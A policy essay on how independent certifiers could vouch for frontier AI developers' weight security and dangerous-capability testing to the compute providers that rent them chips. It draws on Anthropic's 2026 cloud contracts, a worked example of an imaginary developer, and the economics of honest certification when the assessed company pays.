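# Independent certifiers between compute providers and AI developers

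## The parties, the problem and the proposal

Training one of the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Data centres of that size cost so much that many developers, the companies that train the models, rent the chips from a compute provider instead of buying them. A provider that wanted some assurance about safety could set conditions in the rental contract and require an independent certifier to confirm that the developer meets them. The certifier would examine the developer's confidential material and tell the provider only the result.

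Suppose a developer asks a compute provider for 50,000 chips for four months, to train a model more capable than any it has built before. The provider agrees, on two conditions. The developer must guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone with a copy run the model) well enough to keep out a capable thief. It must also test the model for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, before its own staff start to use it. The developer signs a statement that it does both, and the provider has to decide how much to trust that statement.

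Most providers are poorly placed to judge, because their business is power, cooling, networks and billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) finds that a provider could use data it already holds to learn who the customer is, how much computing the customer has used, and probably whether a job is training a large model or running a finished one. The provider would currently need direct access to the customer's code and data to find out what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Even that access might not be enough, because many safety-relevant details take an expert to interpret, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out.

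A provider could hire the experts, but it would then face the second difficulty, that several of the largest providers own all or part of a laboratory that competes with the customer. The experts reading the customer's training code would work for a company that could profit from what they read. Their verdict would also be suspect, because a provider could declare a rival's work unsafe to slow it down, and a provider with a large shareholding in the customer would have a reason to declare it safe.

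### Who rents from whom in late 2026

The fullest public record concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, dated 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed what it owes to three hyperscalers (very large compute providers). According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported that by 2 November an amended filing had raised the Google figure to at least $121.3 billion.

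A fourth provider is SpaceX, whose AI business builds the Grok models. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, and it expected to have the full capacity in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

The imaginary order for 50,000 chips is small beside these contracts. Project Rainier, the cluster that Amazon and Anthropic worked on together during 2025, has a million chips, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 came to $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported an estimate that less than a third of it went to serving Claude's users. A safety condition that covered only research and training would therefore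 still apply to most of the compute Anthropic pays for.

All four providers compete with their customer, Anthropic. In a prospectus passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in May, SpaceX said that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre and that Anthropic had rented capacity there and at Colossus. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build or sell models that compete with Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. They also resell Claude to their cloud customers, and those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic described the cloud companies in its filing as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

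Hindustan Times, carrying Bloomberg's calculations, put Amazon's economic stake in Anthropic at roughly 9% and Google's at at least 6.6%. Such a stake does not necessarily give the holder access to the developer's technical work. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and Amazon has neither a seat on Anthropic's board nor an observer there, according to Mint's *Explained*. Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies do have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". If a provider began to examine its customer's safety measures itself, it would gain technical knowledge on top of this commercial knowledge.

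Anthropic also warned investors that the cloud companies might favour their own products, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists access to computing capacity among the ways they could do so. The warning is a risk factor in a prospectus, where companies disclose anything that might go wrong, so it isn't evidence that any provider has done this. (Whether providers have misused what they know about customers is a separate question, with its own evidence.) The warning still matters for the design of any safety condition, because a developer that already fears losing capacity to its provider's own models will be reluctant to give that provider new grounds for refusing it.

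How a provider could introduce a certificate requirement depends partly on its contract with the developer. The Amazon agreement runs for ten years, and Anthropic cannot cancel it unless Amazon commits a material breach. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference. Unless the agreement already leaves room for a certificate requirement, Amazon would have to renegotiate to add one. The SpaceX agreement of May 2026 let either side leave on 90 days' notice, which would have made it easier for SpaceX to ask for a new condition. But in doing so, SpaceX would have risked losing the fee agreed at the time, $1.25 billion a month.

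Some computing would escape the condition. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, outside partners would supply the land and power and run the sites, while Anthropic would lease the computing capacity, partly to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. A rule that bound only the hyperscalers would miss these sites and give developers one more reason to build them. There is a similar gap for companies that train models on their own chips, because the compute provider and the developer are then the same firm. Heim and colleagues name Meta as a company that supplies computing mostly to itself, and argue that no AI company should be able to escape oversight by classing its use as internal.

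Less is publicly known about other developers. OpenAI has postponed its own share offering until 2027, so no prospectus describes its contracts in the same way. Anthropic's case shows that a frontier developer can depend on its competitors for nearly everything it runs on, but not how common this is.

### Who does what, who pays and who reports to whom

A certification arrangement has five roles. The table shows who would fill each one in the case of the 50,000 chips, under the usual payment arrangement.

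| Role | Task | Who pays for it | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model, rents the chips, states that it meets the conditions | Its own customers and investors | The certifier, to whom it opens its evidence |
| Certifier | Checks the developer's statements against a standard | The developer | The developer, in full; the provider, with the result only |
| Accreditation body | Checks that certifiers are competent and independent, and can withdraw their recognition | The certifiers, through fees, or a government | The public, through a list of recognised certifiers |
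| Scheme owner | Writes the standard, the rules on who may certify and the meaning of a certificate | Undecided; an industry body or a government could do it | The public, through the published rules |
| Relying party (the compute provider) | Releases or withholds the chips on the strength of the certificate | Nobody; it earns the rent | The developer, which learns the decision |

The provider's contract would name the scheme whose certificate it accepts. The developer would choose a certifier from the accreditation body's list, agree dates with it and pay its bill, but would have no say in what counts as a pass, which the scheme owner's standard would define. A hyperscaler should not be the scheme owner, because control over the wording of the standard would give it back the influence over its rival that the certifier was meant to remove.

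The weak point is that the certifier is usually paid by the company it may have to fail, an arrangement economists and auditors call assessed-party-pays. The provider most needs an accurate answer, but it neither pays for the work nor sees the evidence. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. There is some evidence from other industries on whether such measures keep certifiers honest.

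### Attestation, certification and accreditation

Readers often confuse these three words. In the example, the developer writes, "No employee can copy the model's weights without a second person's approval." That is an attestation, a formal statement by the company about itself. It may be true, but nobody outside the company has checked it yet.

To check how a developer guards its model weights, the certifier might read the access logs, interview the engineers and ask one of them to try to copy the weights without anyone's help. If what it finds meets the standard, it issues a certificate that lists the result, its scope, its date and the conditions under which it lapses. The provider can't learn from this certificate whether the developer tests its models for dangerous skills, unless the scope covers that as well.

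The accreditation body checks whether a certifier employs people who can interpret such logs and whether it has ties to the companies it examines. The body does not examine developers, so it is a mistake to call a developer "accredited". An accredited certifier can still get a case wrong. A false pass occurs when it certifies a developer that does not meet the standard. The provider sees only the certificate, so it cannot directly tell a false pass from a sound certificate.

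An audit is broader than a certificate. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Their auditors would write a report with reasons and recommendations. The developer's board and executives would read it in full, and outsiders would read a summarised or redacted version. A provider in the arrangement examined here would get less than the redacted version. It would learn only whether the certificate was granted, what it covers and when it expires. This protects the developer's secrets but leaves the provider unable to notice a weak argument.

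A bare "yes" from a certifier can soon go out of date. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the assessment can mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding expire automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. A four-month training run would outlast many such findings, so a single certificate at the start would not cover the whole run.

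Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out material deception by the developer. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. A certifier working today would therefore have to take part of the developer's account on trust, and its certificate would not prove to a compute provider that the account was true.

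### How things stand

A news search on 4 December 2026 found no compute provider that makes access to its chips conditional on an outside safety certificate. One search is weak evidence that none exists, especially since rental contracts are mostly private. As far as is known, though, the arrangement is still a proposal, and the evidence for and against it is indirect. Published work already describes its parts. Heim and colleagues list checking a customer's licence or certification among the things a provider might do, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme to accredit auditors of frontier AI and a separate body to hold those auditors to account.

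The nearest practical step commits AI developers to outside assessment but leaves out their compute providers. On 29 September 2026 executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) signed an accord at the White House, agreeing, among other things, to have an independent outside party assess whether their safety controls work. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord is voluntary, creates no government certification process and does not identify the auditors. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

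If the companies keep to that date, outside auditors will be working inside several frontier developers by January 2027. But the auditors will examine the signatories' own controls, and a committee of each company's board will oversee the auditors' reports. Google and SpaceX rent out computing as well as building models, but the accord's terms do not require them to ask their computing customers for a certificate. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed the accord.

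Nobody is known to run a scheme like this, so the evidence has to come from related work. Policy papers can show whether the proposed roles are compatible in principle. Economic theory can identify when a certifier gains by passing a client that should fail, and a field experiment from a very different industry can measure how much reports change when the payment changes. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for vetting cloud services, and the older international certification schemes have run long enough to have recorded failures, but mostly against standards more settled than any for frontier AI. Technical pilots can show that a certifier could check a fact without exposing the secret behind it, but not that a developer would let anyone try this on its best model. The first outside assessments of frontier developers are the closest in subject. The law is relevant to what a provider may demand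 and who is liable if a certifier wrongly passes a developer.

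## How the arrangement would work, step by step

Compute providers already decide who may use their chips, measure how much each customer uses and can cut a customer off. Heim and colleagues propose using these powers to give providers four regulatory roles. As securers, providers would protect the buildings, hardware and networks in which models train. As record keepers, they would hold data on who used how much computing, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to its developer. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of what customers say they are running. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off computing for customers that break the rules.

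Providers are weakest as verifiers because they can't check the details of a customer's safety work without reading its code and data. Heim and colleagues consider such access unacceptable as a routine practice, because providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except to keep the machines running or to obey the law. In 2024 they hoped that secure enclaves, hardware-isolated areas of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read, would let customers prove details of their safety work without revealing anything else. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol for running safety benchmarks inside such enclaves.

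In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that providers check their largest customers much as banks check theirs. Before a customer passed a set amount of computing, the provider would establish who runs and owns it and ask what the computing is for. The provider would then monitor whether the customer's use fits that purpose. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. If the law made safety and security practices compulsory, the provider could also ask the customer to confirm that it follows them. Egan and Heim concede that a provider would struggle to verify even a customer's stated purpose.

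An outside certifier could tell the provider whether a developer's account of its safety work is true. Both papers leave open how a provider would learn this, and neither includes a certifier between the provider and the developer.

### One developer's certificate

This example follows the developer that wants 50,000 chips for four months, here called Tarn. The developer, dates and prices are all imaginary. Tarn's chips are due on 1 June 2027, and in January the provider names the scheme whose certificate it will accept.

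Tarn and its certifier have to settle what the certificate will cover. The provider wants Tarn to guard the model's weights against "a capable thief", which is too vague for anyone to pass or fail. The scheme's standard could replace the phrase with one of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, such as level 3. The provider's other condition is that Tarn test the model for dangerous skills before letting its own staff use it, but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. The scheme owner would have to decide which skills count, how hard the testers must try to bring them out, and what result obliges Tarn to restrict the model.

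Tarn has an incentive to keep the certificate's scope narrow. If it keeps backup copies of the weights at a second site, a certificate covering only the main site would be accurate but nearly useless. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let a company technically keep a commitment while defeating its purpose, and they want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry once it has begun.

Tarn needs the chips before the model exists, so in May the certifier cannot examine the model's test results. It can check whether Tarn has a testing plan, staff and outside testers in place, and whether Tarn followed its plan for the previous model. The scheme therefore needs one certificate on security and readiness before Tarn starts using the chips, and another on completed tests before Tarn's staff use the model.

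In February Tarn writes its attestations. The template would be Belfield's (2025) list, in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, of what a developer could disclose before a large run. The list includes the expected dates, the amount of computing, a description of the training data, the expected capability, the plan for watching risks during training, the security measures, and the names of outside testers with the number of weeks they will have. Belfield wrote with governments and the public in mind, but his reasons for withholding some items also apply to a provider with a competing laboratory. Tarn's provider already knows the dates and the number of chips, but not the training data or the expected capability, which a rival would want. Belfield notes that passing sensitive facts through a third party reduces the competition problem.

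The certifier can also check the attestations against one another. Belfield points out that the length of a run, the computing it uses, the size of the dataset and the expected capability should roughly agree, because researchers know approximately how capability grows with the other three. If Tarn has rented enough computing for a record-breaking model but attests that it expects a modest one, the certifier has reason to ask why.

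The certifier spends March and April examining the evidence. To check the attestation about weights, it needs access to Tarn's permission settings, logs and engineers, but hardly any access to the model. To check the testing plan, it might repeat some of the tests on Tarn's previous model, which requires access to that model, test questions and computing time. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats these three resources as partly interchangeable, so an auditor who is refused access to a model's internals can ask for more data or computing time instead. Companies have some reason to refuse, because outsiders can use even ordinary query access to extract training data or train an imitation of the model.

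Brundage and colleagues add precautions against a developer that prepares for the examination. The certifier should confirm that the model it tests is the one the company actually uses. Tarn should agree not to keep the test questions or train on them, and the certifier can plant marked items among them to check later whether it did. None of these precautions establishes that Tarn has shown the certifier everything. An employee can carry weights out on a USB stick, and the logs Tarn hands over may not record it. We have to judge from the evidence on actual assessments how deep an examination must go to detect deliberate concealment.

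In early May the certifier sends its draft findings to Tarn and not to the provider, since a draft may describe weaknesses that Tarn is still repairing. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and supply missing evidence at this stage, and would keep its objections in the record so that nobody can quietly negotiate a finding away. Suppose the certifier finds that two contractors can copy the weights alone. Tarn removes their access, the certifier checks again, and on 14 May it issues a certificate:

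For example, a certificate issued to Tarn Ltd and its wholly owned subsidiaries would record that they met the conditions of version 2 of the standard, part A (weight security, level 3) and part B1 (readiness to test for dangerous skills), on 14 May 2027. It would cover one training run of up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations at the provider's Site 4, along with Tarn's offices and backup site. It would not cover tests of the finished model or any use of the model by Tarn's staff. The certifier would give limited assurance, having relied partly on records that Tarn selected. The certificate would be valid until 30 September 2027, or until a change listed in the annex.

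The provider needs to know the exclusions as much as the result. If it read only "conditions met", it might believe that somebody had tested the new model, when the certifier has confirmed only that Tarn is ready to test it. Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor give the reason for each exclusion, such as denied access. A provider needs these reasons more than most readers do because it cannot see the evidence.

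The certificate controls access to the chips only if the rental contract says so. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could write safety terms into their conditions of service, and that before releasing chips for a large run, a provider could demand proof that the developer has notified the government of it. Under Tarn's contract, the provider would likewise release the 50,000 chips only while the certificate for parts A and B1 is valid, and Tarn could not let its staff use the model until it held a certificate for part B2, based on completed tests.

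The contract must also settle who pays while the chips are idle. At $2 per chip-hour, Tarn's order costs $2.4 million a day. If Tarn stops paying during a suspension, the provider loses that income by enforcing its own rule, which gives it a reason to overlook a lapse. If Tarn must keep paying, a provider with a competing model can stop its rival's work at no cost to itself. The safer contract keeps Tarn paying but doesn't let the provider decide when to stop the chips. They stop when the certifier's public register shows a suspension and start again within a day of its end.

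### Lapse, suspension and appeal

Training alters a model at every step, so if each new version counted as a material change, Tarn's certificate would be void within minutes. The annex has to list changes in the safeguards instead, such as a new storage site, more people with access to the weights, or more computing than the certificate covers. Brundage and colleagues would have the company announce such changes in advance and the auditor flag or downgrade the certificate until the review is complete. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new examination.

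On 9 August Tarn moves its saved copies of the half-trained model to a storage system that 300 more employees can access, but it doesn't tell the certifier until 20 August. The certifier suspends the certificate. The provider can see on the register that the certificate is suspended, but not why, although a competitor may learn something even from the suspension.

Suspension need not destroy the run, because Tarn can save the model's state and resume later. Heim and colleagues also mention milder measures the provider could take: reducing the computing available, switching off only the job that causes concern, or imposing a fine. The contract should tie each measure to a type of lapse. Otherwise the provider would have to judge how serious Tarn's lapse was, which would require the expertise and confidential details that the certifier was meant to spare it from needing.

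Tarn may think the certifier is wrong. Heim and colleagues say that an enforcement scheme should include a process for appeal and corrective action, but do not design one. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disagreements that ordinary review cannot settle, provided it does not delay the audit. Tarn would need a fast appeal, since thirty days of idle chips would cost $72 million in rent. But if the chips always kept running during an appeal, Tarn could finish a four-month run before losing the appeal. A workable rule would let the run continue during a dispute over late paperwork, but stop it while there is evidence that an unauthorised person could copy the weights.

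### What the provider must still do

The provider has to check that the certificate covers the customer. The company that signs the contract may be a subsidiary outside the certificate's scope, or it may sublet the chips to someone else. Egan and Heim would have providers verify the company's registration, identify the people who own at least a quarter of it or otherwise control it, and investigate any sublessors. None of this takes expertise in AI safety, and banks have done similar work for decades.

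The provider also has to check that the amount of computing fits the certificate. According to Heim and colleagues, about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 34% of their peak speed, would take 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, or 5.4 million chip-days. Tarn's 50,000 chips will run for 122 days, or 6.1 million chip-days, so at the same speed they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, just inside the certificate's limit. The same number of newer chips would exceed it. The provider can make this estimate from its billing records without looking at what Tarn computes. The estimate is an upper limit for any single run, because Tarn may spend part of the time on smaller jobs. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers when they reach 50% and 80% of a threshold, which would give Tarn time to apply for a wider certificate. Where the parties trust each other less, chips could in future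 issue signed measurements of the work they have done. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes this for commercial or geopolitical rivals.

Checking what kind of work the chips do is harder. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used technical data about the machines to identify ten types of AI workload with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few hardware configurations, and Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when each error could mean a false report to a regulator. They suggest combining the software with a declaration from the customer, and following up when the two disagree. For Tarn, the software might show that chips hired for training had begun to run a finished model at scale, which would suggest that people were using it before part B2 was complete.

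Tarn needs the provider's help to meet one condition. Its weights are stored on the provider's machines, so a thief could take them through a weakness in the provider's building, staff or network. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a security-conscious provider and a careful customer could together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state's hacking group. A certifier that examined only Tarn would miss part of the risk. The provider therefore either opens its own security arrangements to Tarn's certifier or obtains a separate certificate that Tarn's certifier can rely on.

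### How much a certificate is worth

Even a careful certifier will sometimes be wrong, and the provider needs some idea of how often. Suppose 100 developers apply, 80 comply with the standard, and the certifier passes 95% of those 80. The certificate's value then depends on how many of the 20 non-compliant developers also pass. These figures are illustrative; nobody has measured the actual rates for frontier AI.

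| Share of non-compliant applicants that pass | Compliant developers certified | False passes | Probability that a certified developer complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 2 | 76 ÷ 78 = 97% |
| 60% | 76 | 12 | 76 ÷ 88 = 86% |
| 95% | 76 | 19 | 76 ÷ 95 = 80% |

Before seeing any certificate, the provider would estimate an 80% chance that a given applicant complies. A certificate from a strict certifier raises this estimate to 97%, while one from a lax certifier raises it only to 86%, a small gain for months of work. If non-compliant developers pass as often as compliant ones, the certificate looks identical to a strict certifier's but leaves the estimate at 80%.

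The same calculation shows how reliable a refusal is. The strict certifier refuses 22 developers, of which 18 do not comply. The lax certifier refuses 12, of which 8 do not comply. Both wrongly refuse the same four compliant developers, who would lose their chips unless they won an appeal.

A provider with several large customers should also consider their combined risk. If it has five certified customers and the certifier's errors are independent across customers, the chance that at least one does not comply is about 12% under the strict certifier and 52% under the lax one. A 52% chance would be hard to accept, because a single theft of a very capable model could do great harm.

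Someone has to measure the rate of false passes by re-examining a sample of certified developers, as other fields do with back-checks. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the sample would be tiny, and a provider would have to treat these percentages as degrees of confidence rather than frequencies. Other industries have evidence on whether certifiers who depend on their clients' fees drift towards the bottom row.

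### Who else could judge

The certifier has to be better than the three alternatives: the provider could examine developers itself, a government body could do it, or the provider could accept the attestation unchecked.

| Who judges | Expertise | Confidentiality | Cost | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Can specialise, but few people are qualified | Certifier sees the secrets; provider sees the result | Developer pays, plus the cost of running the scheme | To an accreditation body, once one exists |
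| Provider | Would have to hire it | A possible competitor sees the secrets | Provider pays and passes the cost on in rent | To the customer, through the contract |
| Government body | Depends on its staff and tools | No commercial rival sees the secrets, but a state does | Taxpayers pay, or developers through fees | To legislators and courts |
| Nobody | None needed | Secrets stay with the developer | Close to nothing | Only if a false statement comes to light |

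The provider is the weakest choice of examiner when it also builds models because, as noted earlier, it competes with the developers it would examine. A provider with no AI business and no shares in its customer would avoid that problem, but would still have to recruit specialists to examine only a few customers.

Supporters of private certification sometimes understate the case for a government body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed American framework that assumes a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to examine, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Private certification would need an accreditation body, a scheme owner and several competing certifiers, which is a lot of organizations for about five applicants.

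But the government's role in the same framework is weak. The framework requires the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate a model before its release. CAISI could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the requirement would therefore bind only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up. Brundage and colleagues likewise doubt that governments alone would have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. Heim and colleagues also expect states to have strong incentives to misuse any access to frontier models that an oversight scheme gave them, so a foreign developer may fear a government more than a competitor.

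The certifier could also be a government body. Brundage and colleagues count government entities among the organisations that could carry out audits, so a public body could examine Tarn and send the provider the same one-page certificate. This is probably the quicker way to start while there are so few developers, provided the body has enough staff and its verdict determines whether the chips are released. Private certifiers become more attractive as the number of developers grows, or where developers from several countries would not trust one state with their secrets.

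Accepting the attestation unchecked takes the least effort and has some value. Employees can compare a signed, specific statement with what they see at work, and the provider has grounds for complaint if it proves false. Banking suggests, though, that an unenforced duty may achieve little. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Enforcement also led some customers to split large transactions into smaller ones to stay below the reporting limit.

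Banking also shows that compliance can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. A scheme for frontier training should cost far less in total because it would cover a handful of customers instead of millions, but the cost for each developer could be high because every examination needs scarce specialists.

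### Developers with no landlord, or a more lenient one

A hyperscaler that trains its own models, such as Google, has no outside compute provider to ask it for a certificate. Heim and colleagues regard such cases as especially risky, because the company's computing and AI businesses both want fast progress and would gain from agreeing on a false report. They propose measures that all need a government: direct inspection, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licensing compute providers on the condition that they keep enough distance between the computing business and its customers.

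A hyperscaler that demands a certificate from its customers could publicly commit to holding its own laboratory to the same standard, using the same certifiers and register. This would be only a partial safeguard, because nobody could cut off the laboratory's chips if it failed, but customers and regulators would see the lapse. The commitment would also answer the complaint that the requirement is a way to slow rivals. A developer negotiating with a hyperscaler would have good reason to insist on this commitment.

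Data centres of the kind Anthropic plans would also escape the condition, but they take time to build, and until a developer has all the computing it needs there, it still has to rent the rest. Certificates are also useful to parties other than compute providers. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers, investors and corporate customers to put some pressure on developers to accept audits, and they recommend that governments demand audits before buying AI for sensitive uses. A developer with its own chips might therefore still need the certificate to obtain insurance or a defence contract. They acknowledge that this pressure is uneven. A company that sells nothing yet, such as Safe Superintelligence, has few customers to lose.

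The objection that developers will move to a provider that asks for less is harder to answer. Tarn could take its whole order elsewhere, or it could divide the work so that no provider sees enough computing to ask for a certificate. Heim and colleagues have a good reply to the second tactic. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the computing of the last, so if providers set their threshold just above what the current generation used, a developer would have to spread the next run over more than ten of them. Few companies can supply computing on that scale, and splitting a run among them would be slow and awkward. A provider could also notice a customer using computing fast enough for a frontier run, even if its total stayed below the threshold.

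That reply holds only if all the providers apply the threshold, because Tarn needs just one provider that has 50,000 connected chips and asks no questions. Scarcity would still hold Tarn back. Egan and Heim note that developers have to request large clusters well in advance and prefer one closely connected cluster to scattered machines, so there may not be a lenient provider with room in the month when Tarn needs it. Long contracts with minimum payments also make it expensive to leave a provider. Both obstacles are temporary, because contracts end and providers build more data centres.

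A provider acting alone would therefore carry most of the commercial risk, and might only send the training run to a competitor's data center. The requirement would be much harder to avoid if the few companies able to host such runs introduced it together, though that raises questions of competition law. Even then, a developer could go abroad. Heim and colleagues consider a club of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with comparable oversight. They warn that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the club's members led in chipmaking.

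## Whether certifiers report honestly when the assessed company pays

Suppose Tarn's certifier finds in April that dozens of contractors can copy the model's weights, and that Tarn cannot fix this before its chips are due in June. If the certifier refuses the certificate, Tarn will probably hire a different certifier next year. If it issues the certificate anyway, it keeps Tarn as a client and suffers only if somebody finds out.

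Three quantities determine which choice pays better. Let g be the certifier's gain from a false pass, mainly the future fees of a client it would otherwise lose. Let L be its loss if somebody discovers the false pass, mainly the business of clients who no longer want its certificates. Let p be the probability of discovery. A certifier that cares only about money will report honestly when

p × L > g

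If keeping Tarn as a client is worth $1 million to the certifier and being caught misreporting would cost it $10 million, honest reporting is more profitable as long as the chance of being caught is above 10%. If keeping Tarn is worth $4 million, the chance has to be above 40%.

Honesty is harder to sustain in a market with few developers. If a certifier has n clients of equal value and would lose them all after a discovery, L is n times g, so p must exceed 1/n. The chance of discovery must be above 1% to keep a certifier with 100 clients honest, above 20% for one with five clients, and above 50% for one with two. A lost client is also hard to replace. A restaurant inspector who loses one customer can look for another the same week, so the inspector's g is small, but a certifier that loses one of five frontier developers may never recover the income.

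Other work for the same client raises g further. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen's L was large because it had many other clients to lose, but this did not keep it honest, and it collapsed after the scandal.

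Brundage and colleagues point out that AI assessors need a developer's cooperation to examine its future models, so they may avoid or soften findings that could lead the developer to deny them access. This pressure applies even when the developer doesn't pay the certifier.

### Reputation, shopping and pass marks

Economists have asked when a certifier's reputation alone is enough to keep it honest. In the model that Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, uses, sellers arrive one at a time, each with a product whose quality lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Only the seller knows the quality. An honest certifier would charge a fee f, spend c on an inspection and report what it finds, but it can also offer the seller a top certificate in return for a bribe. Buyers learn the true quality once they use the product, and they never again trust a certifier that lied.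 Rearranged, Strausz's condition for honesty is

δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2f)(f − c) ≥ λ(1 − f)

The right-hand side is the value of the bribe to the certifier. The seller of a worthless product would pay up to 1 − f for a top certificate, and the certifier receives a fraction λ of that payment's value, where λ is 1 for cash and lower for indirect favours such as extra contracts. The left-hand side is the value of staying honest. In each period, a fraction 1 − 2f of sellers buy a certificate, and the certifier earns f − c on each. A dollar earned next period is worth δ today.

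Suppose inspection is free, bribes are in cash and the fee is 0.25, the most profitable fee for an honest monopolist. A single certifier then stays honest only if a dollar next period is worth at least 86 cents to it today. If two certifiers share the market equally, each has half as much future business to protect, and the threshold rises to 92 cents. For a single certifier, cutting the fee to 0.1 also raises the threshold to 92 cents. Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees and many future jobs, and that a single certifier can sustain it at a lower fee than several can.

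In this model, buyers always discover a lie. In practice, a compute provider might never learn that someone had stolen an AI model's weights, let alone that the certifier had missed the weakness the thief used. If buyers discovered only one lie in ten, a monopolist charging 0.25 would have to value next period's dollar at 98 cents or more to report honestly.

Competition between certifiers can do harm even if they are all honest. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models agencies that rate the risk of bonds. A bond's issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for its publication, so it can collect several ratings and publish the most favorable. With two agencies instead of one, investors could learn more, but the issuer also has more chances to get a flattering rating, and the paper finds that the market often works worse as a result.

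Developers could also shop among honest certifiers for a favorable result. Suppose each certifier mistakenly passes 10% of the non-compliant developers it examines. A non-compliant developer that consults three certifiers and shows the provider only the best result has a 27% chance of a false pass, if the certifiers' errors are independent. To prevent this, the scheme's public register would have to record each examination when it begins, so that a developer could not hide one it abandoned.

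Shopping for ratings is most harmful when the people relying on the ratings accept them without checking. Bolton and colleagues give the example of pension fund managers, whose pay hardly depends on how their investments perform. A compute provider is in a similar position because its contract requires it to release the chips when it receives a valid certificate, and it loses rent if it scrutinizes certificates too closely.

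The provider in this arrangement learns only whether the developer passed. Certifiers and their clients may have their own reasons to prefer that format. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under some conditions, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a public planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard. This is another reason for the scheme owner to set the pass mark.

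Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier is less vulnerable to capture by its clients when it reveals less precise information. If the certifier reports only whether a developer passes, for example, a developer that already meets the standard has no higher grade to buy.

The case for having only a few certifiers, or for not letting developers choose their own, is stronger than the case for having more. Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but this is a weak argument for more certifiers here, because the scheme owner decides what a certificate discloses, however many certifiers there are.

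### What happened in credit ratings

Credit ratings offer a partial test of these theories, since rating agencies get most of their fees from the companies whose debts they rate. Strobl and Xia, whose work Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe in their study of pollution auditors, compared ratings from two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Both agencies rated the same companies, so differences between companies cannot explain the gap.

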